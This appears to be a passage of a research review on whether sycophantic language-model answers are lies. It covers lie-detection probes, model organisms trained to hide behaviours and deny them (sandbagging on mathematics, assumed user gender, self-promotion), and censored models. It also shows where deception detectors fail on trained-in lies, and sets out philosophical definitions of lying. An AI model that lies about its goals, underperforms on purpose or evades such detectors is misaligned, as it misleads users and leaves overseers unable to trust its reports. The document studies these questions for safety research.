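The thrashing example is the clearest case of a model setting aside an answer it had worked out, because 24 appears in its reasoning before the final 48. A memorised response seems to have caused the switch. The closest parallel under social pressure is the inconsistent reasoning that Feng and colleagues found, where some chains support one answer and then switch to the suggested one. But this category also includes chains that had not reached any answer, so we can't tell from its size how often a model abandoned a correct conclusion.

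In other cases, the model seems to reason its way into the wrong answer. Duszenko used Claude Opus 4.5 to sort the 1,462 sycophantic anchors by type. In about 48% of them, the tested model gave plausible but false reasoning or misapplied a real scientific concept. In another 34%, it deferred to the user, put supporting the user first, or accepted an option while admitting it fitted poorly. In the remaining 18%, it expressed confusion and then settled on the wrong answer.

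These labels are only a rough guide, because the classifier labelled each sentence in isolation. It labelled "Maybe I should double-check the solubility of sugar and salt" as confused capitulation, although that sentence alone does not capitulate to anything. A model could also write a false argument while still representing the correct answer, or write a deferential sentence after the user has persuaded it. To separate these possibilities, researchers would need to look for a signal of error at the anchor, before the model has written the false claim. The anchor probes were trained to recognise types of sentence, and the tuned lens compared two answers, so neither measured such a signal.

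## How to tell a knowing falsehood from a changed belief or a trained response

A model that answers "Helium" under a neutral prompt and "Hydrogen" under pressure has contradicted itself, but it has not necessarily lied. It may still represent "Hydrogen" as wrong. Alternatively, the user's opinion may have changed what the model treats as true, or training may have linked the user's words to a false output. Most experiments assume that a model under pressure keeps the belief it showed under the neutral prompt. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) describes a case where that assumption probably fails.

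### Gemini told that it is Qwen

Smith and colleagues gave Google's Gemini a system prompt (instructions a developer places before a conversation) stating that it was Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Gemini then identified itself as Qwen. Without that prompt it identifies itself as Gemini, so the usual test would count the new answer as a lie.

Yet Gemini gave up the new identity only after long questioning backed by convincing evidence, or in response to contrived prompts that resembled jailbreaks. When the system prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen" instead, the message "You can stop roleplaying now" was enough to make Gemini drop the identity. The same message almost always worked on prompts from MASK, a benchmark of scenarios that give a model a reason to lie. In one of them, the model plays a Secret Service agent guarding a secure facility under the White House, and the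 President asks whether there has been a breach. Smith and colleagues conclude that the plain statement changed Gemini's belief about itself, while the other prompts only led it to play a part.

They considered whether Gemini was simply obeying its system prompt, but rejected this because "Pretend you are Qwen" is also a system prompt and did not bind Gemini as strongly. That argument is not conclusive, because a model told to pretend can stop when asked and still be following its instruction, whereas the plain version of the prompt does not allow for this. A model determined to lie would also persist. As Smith and colleagues point out, questioning a model is a poor guide to what it believes when it may be keeping up a lie.

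The effect seems to depend on how realistic the prompt is. All four models asked to rate the prompts found the Qwen prompts far more plausible than those from MASK, and obviously fictional identities did not have the same effect. A user who writes "I believe the answer is B" is making an ordinary claim, so sycophantic answers may be closer to the Qwen case than to role-play. If so, the neutral answer is weak evidence of what the model believes after reading the user's opinion.

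### Requirements for a belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements for calling an internal state a belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and none is enough by itself.

Accuracy requires the state, as read by a probe or another method, to be mostly right about statements the model can be expected to know. Truth probes meet this requirement on plain facts. The requirement shouldn't apply to a pressured run, because a model whose belief has changed would be wrong about the world. If a probe scores "Hydrogen" as true under pressure, it may have failed or may have measured the model's belief correctly.

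A coherent probe should give the same verdict on sentences that mean the same thing and opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation. On the Helium question, readings of 0.8 for Hydrogen and 0.7 for Helium could not be degrees of belief, because only one answer can be right and the two add up to more than 1. Early probes failed on negated sentences, but more varied training data largely solved that problem. To test for sycophancy, researchers would apply the probe to the user's claim, its negation and the correct answer, all in the same run in which the user pressures the model.

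The evidence on sycophancy is weakest on uniformity, the requirement that one method of reading a model's beliefs work across subjects. The probes that Ying and colleagues trained on facts transferred poorly to sycophantic answers, although a probe trained jointly on both did well. Herrmann and Levinstein regard uniformity as a practical requirement. A model might track truth differently in each domain, but then researchers could not read its beliefs in a new domain without already knowing the answers. They also think better methods may reveal uniformity where simple linear probes do not.

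To meet the requirement of use, the internal state must guide the model's output. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that recommends an umbrella for a walk in the rain. If researchers alter its internal state so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false, and it then recommends a newspaper, the model was probably using that state as a belief. Removing Pandey's error direction from Llama-3.3-70B made it agree more often with users who were wrong, so the model does use something along that direction. But removing the truth directions in Ghosh's experiment left most of the persona's effect in place. The effect a belief should have on output is also hard to specify in advance, because an honest speaker and a liar use the same belief to give opposite answers.

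None of the sycophancy experiments shows a single internal state that meets all four requirements while a model agrees with a wrong user. Even if one did, Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how a model's beliefs should change during a conversation. The standard rule for a rational agent that learns evidence *E* is

*P*₁(·) = *P*₀(· | *E*),

which means that its new probabilities equal its old ones conditional on *E*. Applied to the earlier example, the rule shows how much trust in the user a changed belief would imply. Helium led by 3 logits under the neutral prompt and trailed by 2 after the user's opinion. For evidence alone to cause that change, the user would have to be exp(5) ≈ 148 times as likely to name Hydrogen when it is right as when Helium is right. Someone who names Hydrogen in 90% of the cases where it is right could name it in only 0.6% of those where Helium is. Few users are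 that reliable, so if the model's belief did change, it changed by more than the evidence justified. That is compatible with the changed-belief account, since a belief can be sincere and badly supported.

### Trained models that may not be lying

To get clear examples of lying, researchers often train a *model organism*, a model deliberately given a fault so that they can study it. Cooney and two colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute questioned whether such models really lie. They define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false in the context where it makes the statement. Suppose training teaches a model to say that the sky is green. The model is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. It may instead have come to believe that the sky is green, or it may have learned to output "green" without representing the statement as false.

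Cooney examined seven families of model organisms with public weights and found limited evidence of belief in most of them. The developers of three families had checked only behaviour, such as whether a model performed badly until it received a password. One of these teams wrote that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging", meaning deliberately underperforming. Models in another family give hints about a secret word but never say it. The word does not appear in the training data, but a model could have learned which hints to give without representing the word.

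The strongest existing case was Gender Secret, a model trained to treat every user as having a particular gender and to deny knowing it. But when Cooney gave the female-user version new tasks, it assumed the user was male 23% of the time.

Many model organisms are built on Llama 3.3 70B, which describes itself unreliably even without special training. When Cooney asked it about four faults it did not have, such as inventing citations, it falsely reported having them on 17.5% to 20% of the questions. Two newer Qwen models did so on at most 2.5%. A model organism built on Llama may therefore deny its hidden behaviour because it lacks an accurate representation of what it does.

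### Thirteen model organisms with checked beliefs

Cooney designed seven hidden behaviours and trained each into two reasoning models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One of the 14 resulting models did not lie consistently enough to use, which left 13 model organisms. In two of the behaviours, the model assumes that the user is female or male. In another, it underperforms on mathematics questions in English. The other four include inventing citations about AI safety and subtly promoting the model over its competitors.

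To train each model, Cooney wrote a system prompt that described the behaviour and told the model to deny it when asked. The base model followed this prompt while answering about 2,000 questions, and GPT-5.5 lightly edited its reasoning and answers. Cooney then removed the system prompt and trained the model on the edited transcripts, so that it would behave the same way without instructions.

In one example, a user asks for a French translation of a sentence about going to a bakery. The model reasons that the user is female and writes "je suis allée", with the feminine ending. When the user asks directly about their gender, the model reasons that it knows but should deny this, and replies that it has no such information.

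Cooney kept only the replies whose reasoning showed the hidden belief. But the model had learned to write such reasoning during training, so the text might not reflect what produced the answer. Cooney therefore added new kinds of tasks for the gender and mathematics behaviours that depended on the belief without asking about it. One disguised a mathematics problem as a puzzle in a hedge-fund interview. The models trained to underperform reasoned about doing so on 94% of new mathematics questions. The gender models acted on the intended gender in 60% of cases for Qwen 3.5 and 78% for Qwen 3.6, compared with 49% for an earlier male version. Even a model with a firm belief would score below 100%, because many of these tasks have acceptable answers that do not depend on gender. For the other four behaviours, the evidence of belief is the written reasoning.

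Cooney acknowledges that these checks are circular. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection, so the test can include only lies that some method has already exposed. Suppose a model tells 100 lies, and in 60 cases its reasoning reveals what it believes. The filter discards the other 40, so a detector that reads the reasoning seems to catch nearly every lie. Smith and colleagues add that researchers cannot use such labels to tell whether a detector responds to lies or to reasoning about lying.

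### Prompted lies and trained-in lies

Cooney tested four detectors on these models:

- **The Apollo probe**, from Apollo Research, reads internal vectors across the whole reply. Its training data consist of factual statements that follow instructions to be honest or deceptive.
- **The Did-You-Lie probe** reads the vector at the model's yes-or-no answer to "did you lie in the last message?"
- **The unrelated-questions classifier** asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the possible lie, and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the answers.
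- **The chain-of-thought judge** is GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's reasoning and reply without the system prompt.

For comparison, Cooney built a set of prompted lies from trivia questions that each model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. The set uses 64 prompts that encourage lying through pressure, role-play or direct instruction, and 64 that encourage honesty. The table gives median results for the three detectors that do not read the reasoning. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, so random guessing scores 0.5.

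| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The chain-of-thought judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on trained-in lies, but the filter on the reasoning favoured it.

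Part of the drop comes from the cut-off. Cooney set each cut-off so that the detector flagged 1% of replies to ordinary requests. The Apollo probe still ranked trained-in lies above honest answers 75% of the time, but few of the lies scored above the cut-off. A detector that flagged 5% of lies and 1% of honest answers would have a balanced accuracy of 0.52.

Cooney also gave the gender instructions as a system prompt to a Qwen 3.5 27B that had not been fine-tuned, to separate the effect of training from that of the behaviour. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions were near chance here too, so they fail on this kind of lie whether it comes from prompting or fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its lower score on the fine-tuned model. Fine-tuning may have changed how the model represents a lie, or it may have produced some denials that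 the model does not represent as false.

The way the cut-off was set had also inflated an earlier result. In 2025, Apollo Research reported that its probe caught at least 96% of lies while flagging 1% of honest replies. Cooney could reproduce that figure only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The code set the cut-off from individual token scores pooled across replies, although the described method averages the scores within each reply. With the cut-off corrected, the probe caught 73.2% of lies on the same role-play dataset.

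### Transfer between kinds of lie

Liars' Bench, published in 2025, includes both prompted and trained-in lies. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used it in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* to study how much access an outside auditor needs. They trained small neural-network probes on lies that models were instructed to tell, then tested the probes on three other kinds. In the first, the model denies knowing the answer after a user states a harmful purpose. In the second, the same pressure leads the model to choose a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. In the third, the model claims the opposite of its established self-description.

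With full access to the internal vectors, the probes had an average AUROC of 0.99 on new examples of instructed lies, but only 0.67 on the other kinds. The kind closest to the Helium case is choosing a different answer under harmful pressure, where the probes performed at chance (0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral). Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had partly learned to detect the instruction to lie. In Llama, the probes transferred best to false self-descriptions, where the system prompt can also contain such an instruction. On average, probes trained on more instructed lies transferred slightly worse.

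The labels may also be wrong. For most of these lies, Liars' Bench infers belief from what a model says in another context, as the usual test for sycophancy does. A false self-description could reflect a changed belief, and Smith and colleagues based their Qwen experiment on the self-description part of the benchmark. Cooney checked the dataset of changed answers for Llama 3.3 70B with another model, which disagreed with the supposedly correct answer in 34% of the samples labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. A wrong answer key makes it less certain that the model knew the answer, though the label could still be right, because whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes and not on the facts.

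Later probes did much better on Cooney's model organisms. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts of 28 kinds. Most of the falsehoods in these transcripts contradict something earlier in the same conversation, so labeling them does not require guessing what a particular model believes. The best probes combine information from many layers and tokens.

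For the hardest test, Hollinsworth and colleagues compared pairs of model organisms that both denied the same hidden goal. One was lying and the other was honest, so their words alone could not distinguish them. They removed the reasoning and added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" after the denial. Seven of the eight model organisms came from Cooney. The probes had an AUROC between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models, and 0.63 on the one that underperforms at mathematics. The models' preference between answering yes and no did about as well as the probes. Hollinsworth and colleagues had also kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning, so the circularity remains.

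Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the mathematics model may not believe it has the hidden goal when someone asks about it. After they added an example of the behaviour to the conversation, the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93. But the example also gives the model new evidence about itself, so the example may have created the belief. Treating a probe's failure as a sign that the belief is missing is also risky, because then no failure would count as evidence against the probe. Hollinsworth and colleagues did, however, compare the result with a second method, in which another model describes the internal vectors in words.

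Hollinsworth and colleagues' own model organism shows how much a belief can depend on context. They trained it to steer business customers towards a fictional company, Bird Labs, and to deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. At a cut-off that flagged 2% of honest answers, the probe flagged 94% of the denials to business customers but only 2% of the denials to free users, although the weights and the question were the same. They suggest that the model's persona for free users "believes" it has no hidden goal.

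They also tested something close to sycophancy. They kept questions that a model answered with the same letter in all ten neutral attempts, then added a hint from a supposed answer key that led it to a different letter. Afterwards they asked it, "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?" In Qwen models with 9 billion parameters or more, both the best probe and the model's own yes-or-no preference almost perfectly identified the changed answers. This shows that the model can detect that the hint changed its answer, but not that it represents the answer as false. Someone honestly persuaded by an answer key would also say they would have answered differently without it.

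### Censored models

Censored Chinese models let researchers study trained-in falsehood without having to train a model to lie. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions on topics such as the Tiananmen Square protests and Falun Gong. The models often gave false answers but sometimes answered truthfully.

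The truth about the censored topics is clearly in the weights. When Casademunt and colleagues trained the smaller model on honest answers about unrelated subjects, the share of reference facts it revealed over ten replies per question rose from 26% to 73%. None of the data in that training concerned the censored topics, so the model must have learned the facts earlier.

It is less clear whether the models represent their answers as false while giving them. Some of the evidence suggests a trained response. Placing 16 truthful answers to other questions before the sensitive question made the models much more honest, but ordinary chat exchanges unrelated to honesty also helped. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that censorship training may lose its effect in longer conversations. If training had taught the models to give the official answer when a sensitive question opens a conversation, putting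 other material before the question would weaken that response without changing any belief.

Other results suggest that the models can recognise the falsehoods. When shown their own answers as if another model had written them, the models classified the answers as true or false almost as well as GPT-4.1 mini, an uncensored model. But this again measures knowledge in a different context from the one in which the models gave the answers. When asked directly about errors in its last reply, the smaller model confessed more often after truthful replies than after untruthful ones.

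Casademunt and colleagues also used linear probes, which classified the smaller model's answers almost as well as the model itself did when asked. The researchers take this as further evidence that censored models represent whether their statements are true. However, each training pair contained the same reply, such as the true statement that the blue whale is the largest mammal, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. A probe trained this way learns to tell the two instructions apart and may not measure truth at all.

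Hollinsworth and colleagues report even better detection on the same 90 questions, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model. They used only replies that a judge model rated as almost certainly deceptive or almost entirely truthful. This makes the labels more reliable but leaves out the ambiguous replies a monitor would also have to classify.

Written reasoning gives mixed evidence about what happens while a censored model answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) found that DeepSeek's reasoning differed markedly from its final answers on subjects such as civic rights and public mobilisation, which suggests that the answers omit some of the information in the reasoning. Omitting information is not the same as stating a falsehood, however. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found the official line on Taiwan in DeepSeek R1's reasoning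 itself. One passage presents Taiwan's place in China as historical fact, as a model with a changed belief might. Another includes the statement that "we must accurately convey the core position of the One China principle", which reads more like a rule about what to output. Since both passages come from the same model, its reasoning does not show whether it believes the line or has only learned to repeat it.

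### From small models to the frontier

Most experiments on the internal causes of sycophancy use models with 2 to 9 billion parameters, and few go beyond 72 billion. Cooney tested prompted lies in 31 open-weight models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models. The rank correlation between a detector's balanced accuracy on a model and that model's score on a general capability index ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

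The table groups Cooney's 31 models by capability and averages the balanced accuracy within each group.

| Capability index | Models | Apollo probe | Did-You-Lie probe | Chain-of-thought judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9–19 | 10 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| 23–39 | 10 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| 42–46 | 6 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 47–54 | 5 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.96 |

The improvement stops before the top group, and the Did-You-Lie probe does worse there. With only five models this could be chance, but the result gives no reason to expect detection to keep improving in frontier models. The judge's low average in the bottom group comes mainly from Llama 3.3 and two Gemma 3 models, which do not write separate reasoning for it to read. Cooney did not ask any model to hide its lies from the judge, and more capable models may become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning.

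Trained-in lies have not been tested across a comparable range of models. Cooney's 13 model organisms are built on two closely related 27-billion-parameter models, and all eight that Hollinsworth and colleagues tested use one of those two. Hollinsworth and colleagues also applied their probes to much larger open-weight models, including Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3, but they did not test lies about hidden goals in those models.

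The strongest models of late 2026 come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which do not release the weights. Outside researchers can pressure these models and record what they say, but cannot train a probe on the models' internal vectors. Hollinsworth and colleagues could use Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol only as monitors that read other models' transcripts. Most public knowledge of such models' internal processing comes from the developers, as with Anthropic's reports on Claude.

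Goyal and colleagues found that auditors may not need full access to a model to detect kinds of lie they already have examples of. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised the AUROC by 0.13 on average. Each additional layer added 0.01 or less, although detection on Mistral kept improving. For unfamiliar kinds of lie, more access sometimes made detection worse. A developer could help outside auditors by sharing the vectors from a single layer, but the auditors would still need examples of the lies the model tells.

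## Whether a knowing falsehood without a plan is deception

If the override account is right about the Helium question, the model represents "Hydrogen" as wrong and gives that answer anyway. Many people would call this a lie, but the override account does not involve a plan to mislead the user, and philosophers disagree about whether a lie requires one. AI researchers disagree in the same way about deception, so some count all sycophancy as deceptive and others exclude it.

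### Definitions of lying

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition of lying has four conditions: the speaker makes a statement, believes it to be false, addresses it to another person, and intends that person to believe it. The statement does not have to be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, though he thinks the comrade is elsewhere. The prisoner has lied even though the comrade turns out to be in the cemetery.

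A lie does not have to succeed, and the person addressed does not have to exist. Someone who mistakes a wax dummy for a person can lie to it. So a model could in principle lie to the invented users in sycophancy experiments, as long as it takes them to be real.

A statement made to please someone can still be a lie. A man who finds his wife's dress ugly but tells her it looks good is telling a white lie, because he wants her to believe him. A servant who tells an unwelcome visitor "Madam is not at home" may not be lying, if both understand it as a polite refusal. Sycophantic agreement on a factual question is closer to the remark about the dress, since the user has no reason to read an answer like "Hydrogen" as a courtesy.

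Other philosophers think that lying does not require an intention to deceive. In their example, a student who cheated tells a dean that he did not. The student assumes the dean knows he is guilty, but the dean punishes only students who confess. The student is not trying to convince anyone, yet he seems to be lying. The philosopher Roy Sorensen therefore defines lying as "just asserting what one does not believe". Cooney also leaves out the intention to deceive, but acknowledges that the everyday meaning of the word usually includes it.

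A definition of lying that doesn't require an intention to deceive may still require other intentions. It has to separate lies from jokes and fiction, usually by requiring that the speaker assert the statement or guarantee its truth. The philosophers Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan argue that making a statement involves intending the hearer to recognise that the words have their standard meaning. An assistant's reply to a factual question looks like an assertion because users rely on it, but their reliance doesn't show whether the model intends anything by it.

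Philosophers also dispute the belief condition. Some think a liar need not believe the statement is false, only lack the belief that it is true. On their view, a person who has no idea whether a bridge is safe, but says without qualification that it is, has lied. This matters for sycophancy because a model under pressure may not internally represent the user's claim as either true or false.

### Definitions of deception

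People can deceive without saying anything false. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. Mary replies, truthfully, that Valentino has been ill for the past two weeks, but she had a date with him the night before. Philosophers call this *paltering*.

Unlike lying, deception has to succeed. In the traditional definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A sycophantic answer doesn't cause a new false belief, because the user already thinks the answer is Hydrogen. A broader definition also includes causing someone to keep a false belief that they would otherwise have given up. The model's agreement could deceive the user in this sense only if the user is a real person, not one invented for an experiment, and would have accepted a correction.

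*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception as a language model's deliberate attempt, successful or not, to conceal or fabricate facts to create or maintain a belief that the model considers false. This includes agreeing with a mistaken user, but only if the agreement is deliberate.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) gives a formal definition of deception, in which an agent *S* deceives an agent *T* about a proposition φ if

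1. *S* intentionally causes *T*'s decision,
2. *T* has a false belief about φ, and
3. *S* does not believe φ.

The definition tests for intention with a counterfactual. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome would make the agent willing to choose a different policy. Suppose a weak army holds its position so that the enemy will think it is strong and stay away. The army intends to prevent an attack, because if the enemy were certain to stay away, the army would have no reason to prefer holding its position to retreating. The same test could apply to a sycophantic model. If the model agrees with the user to win approval, it should have no reason to agree when approval is certain or impossible.

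Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define a system as deceptive if it systematically causes false beliefs in others as a means to some outcome other than the truth. The system itself needs no beliefs or intentions. One of their examples is a simulated robot hand trained to grasp a ball. Human reviewers watched through a single camera and rewarded what looked like success. The system learned to place the hand between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to grasp the ball. It did not have to represent the reviewers, because training had selected the movement that misled them.

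Park and colleagues count sycophancy as deception on the same grounds, but they call it a more complex case than strategic deception because the system may not "know" that it is producing false beliefs. A later survey, also titled *AI Deception* (2025), classes sycophancy as an "emotional and social form of deception".

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, adopt this broad definition but divide deception by its cause. In their example, a model tells a user that strong clinical evidence supports taking a supplement for anxiety. The model may lack the facts and produce a plausible sentence. It may have access to negative evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have a goal that the false belief would serve, such as keeping the user engaged. Only a model with such a goal deceives *strategically*. Shi and colleagues call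 the other cases *behavioural* deception and place most current sycophancy among them.

### One sycophantic answer under four accounts

Whether the reply "Hydrogen" is a lie or a deception depends on the definition and on what happens inside the model. The table is based on the assumptions that the reply is an assertion and that real users keep their false beliefs because of such replies.

| Account | The model asserts what it believes to be false | The model intends to mislead the user | The model systematically produces false beliefs, as Park and colleagues define it |
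|---|---|---|---|
| Override | Yes | Not established | Yes |
| Redirected retrieval | Only if it also registers the error | Not established | Yes |
| Changed belief | No | No | Depends on why it defers |
| Trained response | No | No | Yes |

Under the override account, the answer is a lie if lying only requires asserting what one believes to be false. The traditional definition also requires an intent to make the user believe that the answer is Hydrogen. Pandey, whose experiments provide much of the evidence for the override account, uses "lying" only for a signal that distinguishes true assertions from false ones, and makes no claim about knowledge or intent.

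A model can knowingly state a falsehood and then reveal it. Smith and colleagues describe a prompt in which a user asks a biology question, says that the correct answer will help them make a biological weapon, and demands a one-letter reply. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately to disrupt the user's plan. A speaker trying to deceive would not add that explanation. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma was trying to combine a refusal with the one-letter format, though it may also have been trying to deceive and failed to suppress the explanation.

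If the opinion redirects retrieval, the model selects Hydrogen without first selecting Helium. It may still represent Hydrogen as wrong, and then the answer counts as a lie on the same terms as before. If it represents Hydrogen as neither right nor wrong, the answer is a lie only for philosophers who think a speaker can lie by saying something they don't believe, even if they don't believe it is false.

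A model whose belief has changed is sincere, so it neither lies nor intentionally deceives. It may still deceive in the sense used by Park and colleagues, depending on why it gives too much weight to what the user says. If training rewarded agreement because people liked it, the false beliefs result from pursuing something other than truth, which fits their definition. The answer looks more like an honest mistake if the model only overestimated how reliable users are.

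A trained response involves no belief that the answer is false and no aim to mislead. But it may also involve no belief that the answer is true, which would again satisfy the weaker belief condition. A parrot that repeats "Hydrogen" doesn't believe it either, so anyone who accepts that condition must explain why the model is asserting something and the parrot isn't.

### Levels of deception in animals

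Biologists face a similar problem with animals, which can mislead others without planning to. A 1986 book on deceit in humans and other animals, edited by Robert Mitchell and Nicholas Thompson, introduced a scale of deception. Smith and colleagues adapt the scale to AI systems, using four examples.

- **The stick insect.** Its body resembles a twig, so predators overlook it. The insect does nothing to produce this effect and cannot stop producing it.
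- **The opossum.** It plays dead when it feels threatened. The behaviour responds to the situation, but it is instinctive.
- **The dog at the door.** It whines as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden. It may have learned only that whining opens the door.
- **The poker player.** A player with a weak hand bets heavily so that the opponent will think the hand is strong and fold. The player chooses the bet because of its effect on the opponent's belief.

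Smith and colleagues group the opossum and the dog together as *conditioned* deception, because the difference between innate and learned behaviour has no obvious equivalent in a language model. One AI example is a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. It has probably learned a response to the name and isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

Knowing the truth while signalling something false doesn't require a plan to deceive. A dog that whines to go out when it doesn't need the toilet presumably has accurate information about its need, but it can whine without any idea of what its owner believes. Similarly, a model that registers a user's error and agrees anyway has information that contradicts its answer, but the answer could be a learned response to the user's opinion.

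An experimenter can distinguish the dog's whining from the poker player's bluff by changing what the audience is likely to believe. If the dog keeps whining when the owner is clearly sceptical, this suggests a conditioned response, because a dog trying to change the owner's mind would have a reason to stop or try something else. Likewise, a poker player who knew that the opponent had seen the cards would not bluff.

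### The audience test applied to sycophancy

A sycophantic model adjusts its answers to what the user believes, but this does not pass the test, because the user's opinion could trigger agreement just as the name Alice triggers a wrong answer. The test requires keeping the opinion constant and changing whether agreeing would achieve anything.

The private-grader experiment by Shapira and colleagues comes close to showing a knowing falsehood without a plan. The models agreed with the user's false belief about as often when the user would never see the reply, although such a reply can neither preserve that belief nor win approval. This suggests that the models intended neither outcome, unless they ignored or disbelieved what they were told about the grader.

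Other versions could vary how likely the user is to notice that the agreement is false. One user might say, "I believe the answer is B, but I have the answer key and will check your reply." A model that agreed in order to seem right would have less reason to agree here, because the user would find the error. But the warning also encourages careful answers, so a more accurate reply would not necessarily show that the model had taken into account what the user would believe. Asking outright for honest disagreement would be a worse test, because the model could disagree just by following the instruction.

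Information about the user can also be evidence about the answer. A model trying to deceive might target novices because they are easier to fool, while a model that trusts its sources should defer more to experts. In the experiments that attributed wrong answers to people of different rank, answers from higher-ranked people had more influence, which looks more like trust than a search for easy targets.

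A model can treat audiences differently without having a plan. Park and colleagues describe an experiment in which language models answered questions about common misconceptions less accurately when the user's profile was "very uneducated". They suggest that the models may have learned this pattern from ordinary text, where questions with poor spelling and grammar tend to receive worse answers. This is a simpler explanation than a strategy, in which a model might give such users worse answers because they are less likely to notice errors. The audience test is therefore more informative when the training data contains no similar pattern for the model to copy.

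### Indifference to truth

Liars pay attention to the truth, as honest speakers do, because they say the opposite of what they believe. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used the word *bullshit* for speech without regard to whether it is true. A salesperson who says whatever will close the sale, true or not, is bullshitting in this sense.

Frankfurt's account of bullshit also involves intent, because bullshitters pretend merely to convey information while trying to influence what their audience thinks. Some later writers therefore distinguish *hard* bullshit, in which speakers conceal their motives, from *soft* bullshit, in which they are only indifferent to truth. If a model gives a trained response without internally representing whether it is true, the response fits soft bullshit better than lying.

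Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, propose a way to measure indifference. For each statement, they take the model's belief *p*, the probability it assigns to the statement being true, and its explicit claim *y*, which is 1 for "true" and 0 for "false". The Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |*r*(*p*, *y*)|,

where *r* is the correlation between belief and claim across many statements. If the claims follow the beliefs, *r* is near +1 and the index is near 0. If the claims systematically reverse the beliefs, *r* is near −1 and the index is again near 0. Liang and colleagues interpret this reversal as lying. An index near 1 means that the claims have little to do with the beliefs.

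When the index is applied to sycophancy, it depends heavily on which users a model interacts with. The table shows a hypothetical model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to each of two true statements and 0.1 to each of two false ones. In the last two columns, the model always agrees with the user.

| Statement | Belief *p* | Sincere claim | Claim when users are always wrong | Claim when users are right half the time |
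|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (true) | 0.9 | True | False | True |
| B (true) | 0.9 | True | False | False |
| C (false) | 0.1 | False | True | True |
| D (false) | 0.1 | False | True | False |
| Correlation *r* | | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Bullshit Index | | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A model's habit of agreeing with users counts as lying when every user is wrong, as in most sycophancy experiments, and as bullshit when half of them are right. "Bullshit" seems the more accurate description of the habit, since the model agrees whether or not the user is right. But some of its answers still contradict what it believes. A model can therefore be indifferent to truth in general and still say something it believes is false on a particular occasion.

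In their main experiment, Liang and colleagues gave assistants information about products and let them advise shoppers. Either the product had the feature the shopper wanted, the product lacked it, or the assistant had no information about the feature. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had the feature.

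| What the assistant was told | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| No information | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. Before this training, the model was about seven times as likely to claim the feature when the product had it as when it didn't. Afterwards it was only 1.4 times as likely, so the truth still had some influence. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model mainly stopped being committed to reporting the truth, rather than becoming confused about it.

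They measured the model's beliefs with separate multiple-choice questions and read the probability of the first token in each answer. This method has the same weakness as the neutral test. If the sales conversation had changed the belief, the claims would be sincere and the index would wrongly indicate indifference.

Liang and colleagues estimated how much each kind of misleading language reduced the value of shoppers' choices. After the training, the most harmful kind was paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, for example by praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks.

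### Whether the label matters

Park and colleagues argue that disputes over definitions should not delay a response, because "definitional debates will provide little comfort" if AI systems systematically spread false beliefs. A person who leaves a conversation still thinking that the answer is Hydrogen is equally misinformed whether or not the model planned this. They also think a lie detector that compares a system's output with its internal representation of truth could address both sycophancy and strategic deception.

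That remedy works for sycophancy only when the model internally represents its statement as false. If the model's belief has changed, its output and internal representation agree, so the detector has no mismatch to find. Even people who don't care about intent therefore need to know which account is correct in order to choose a remedy.

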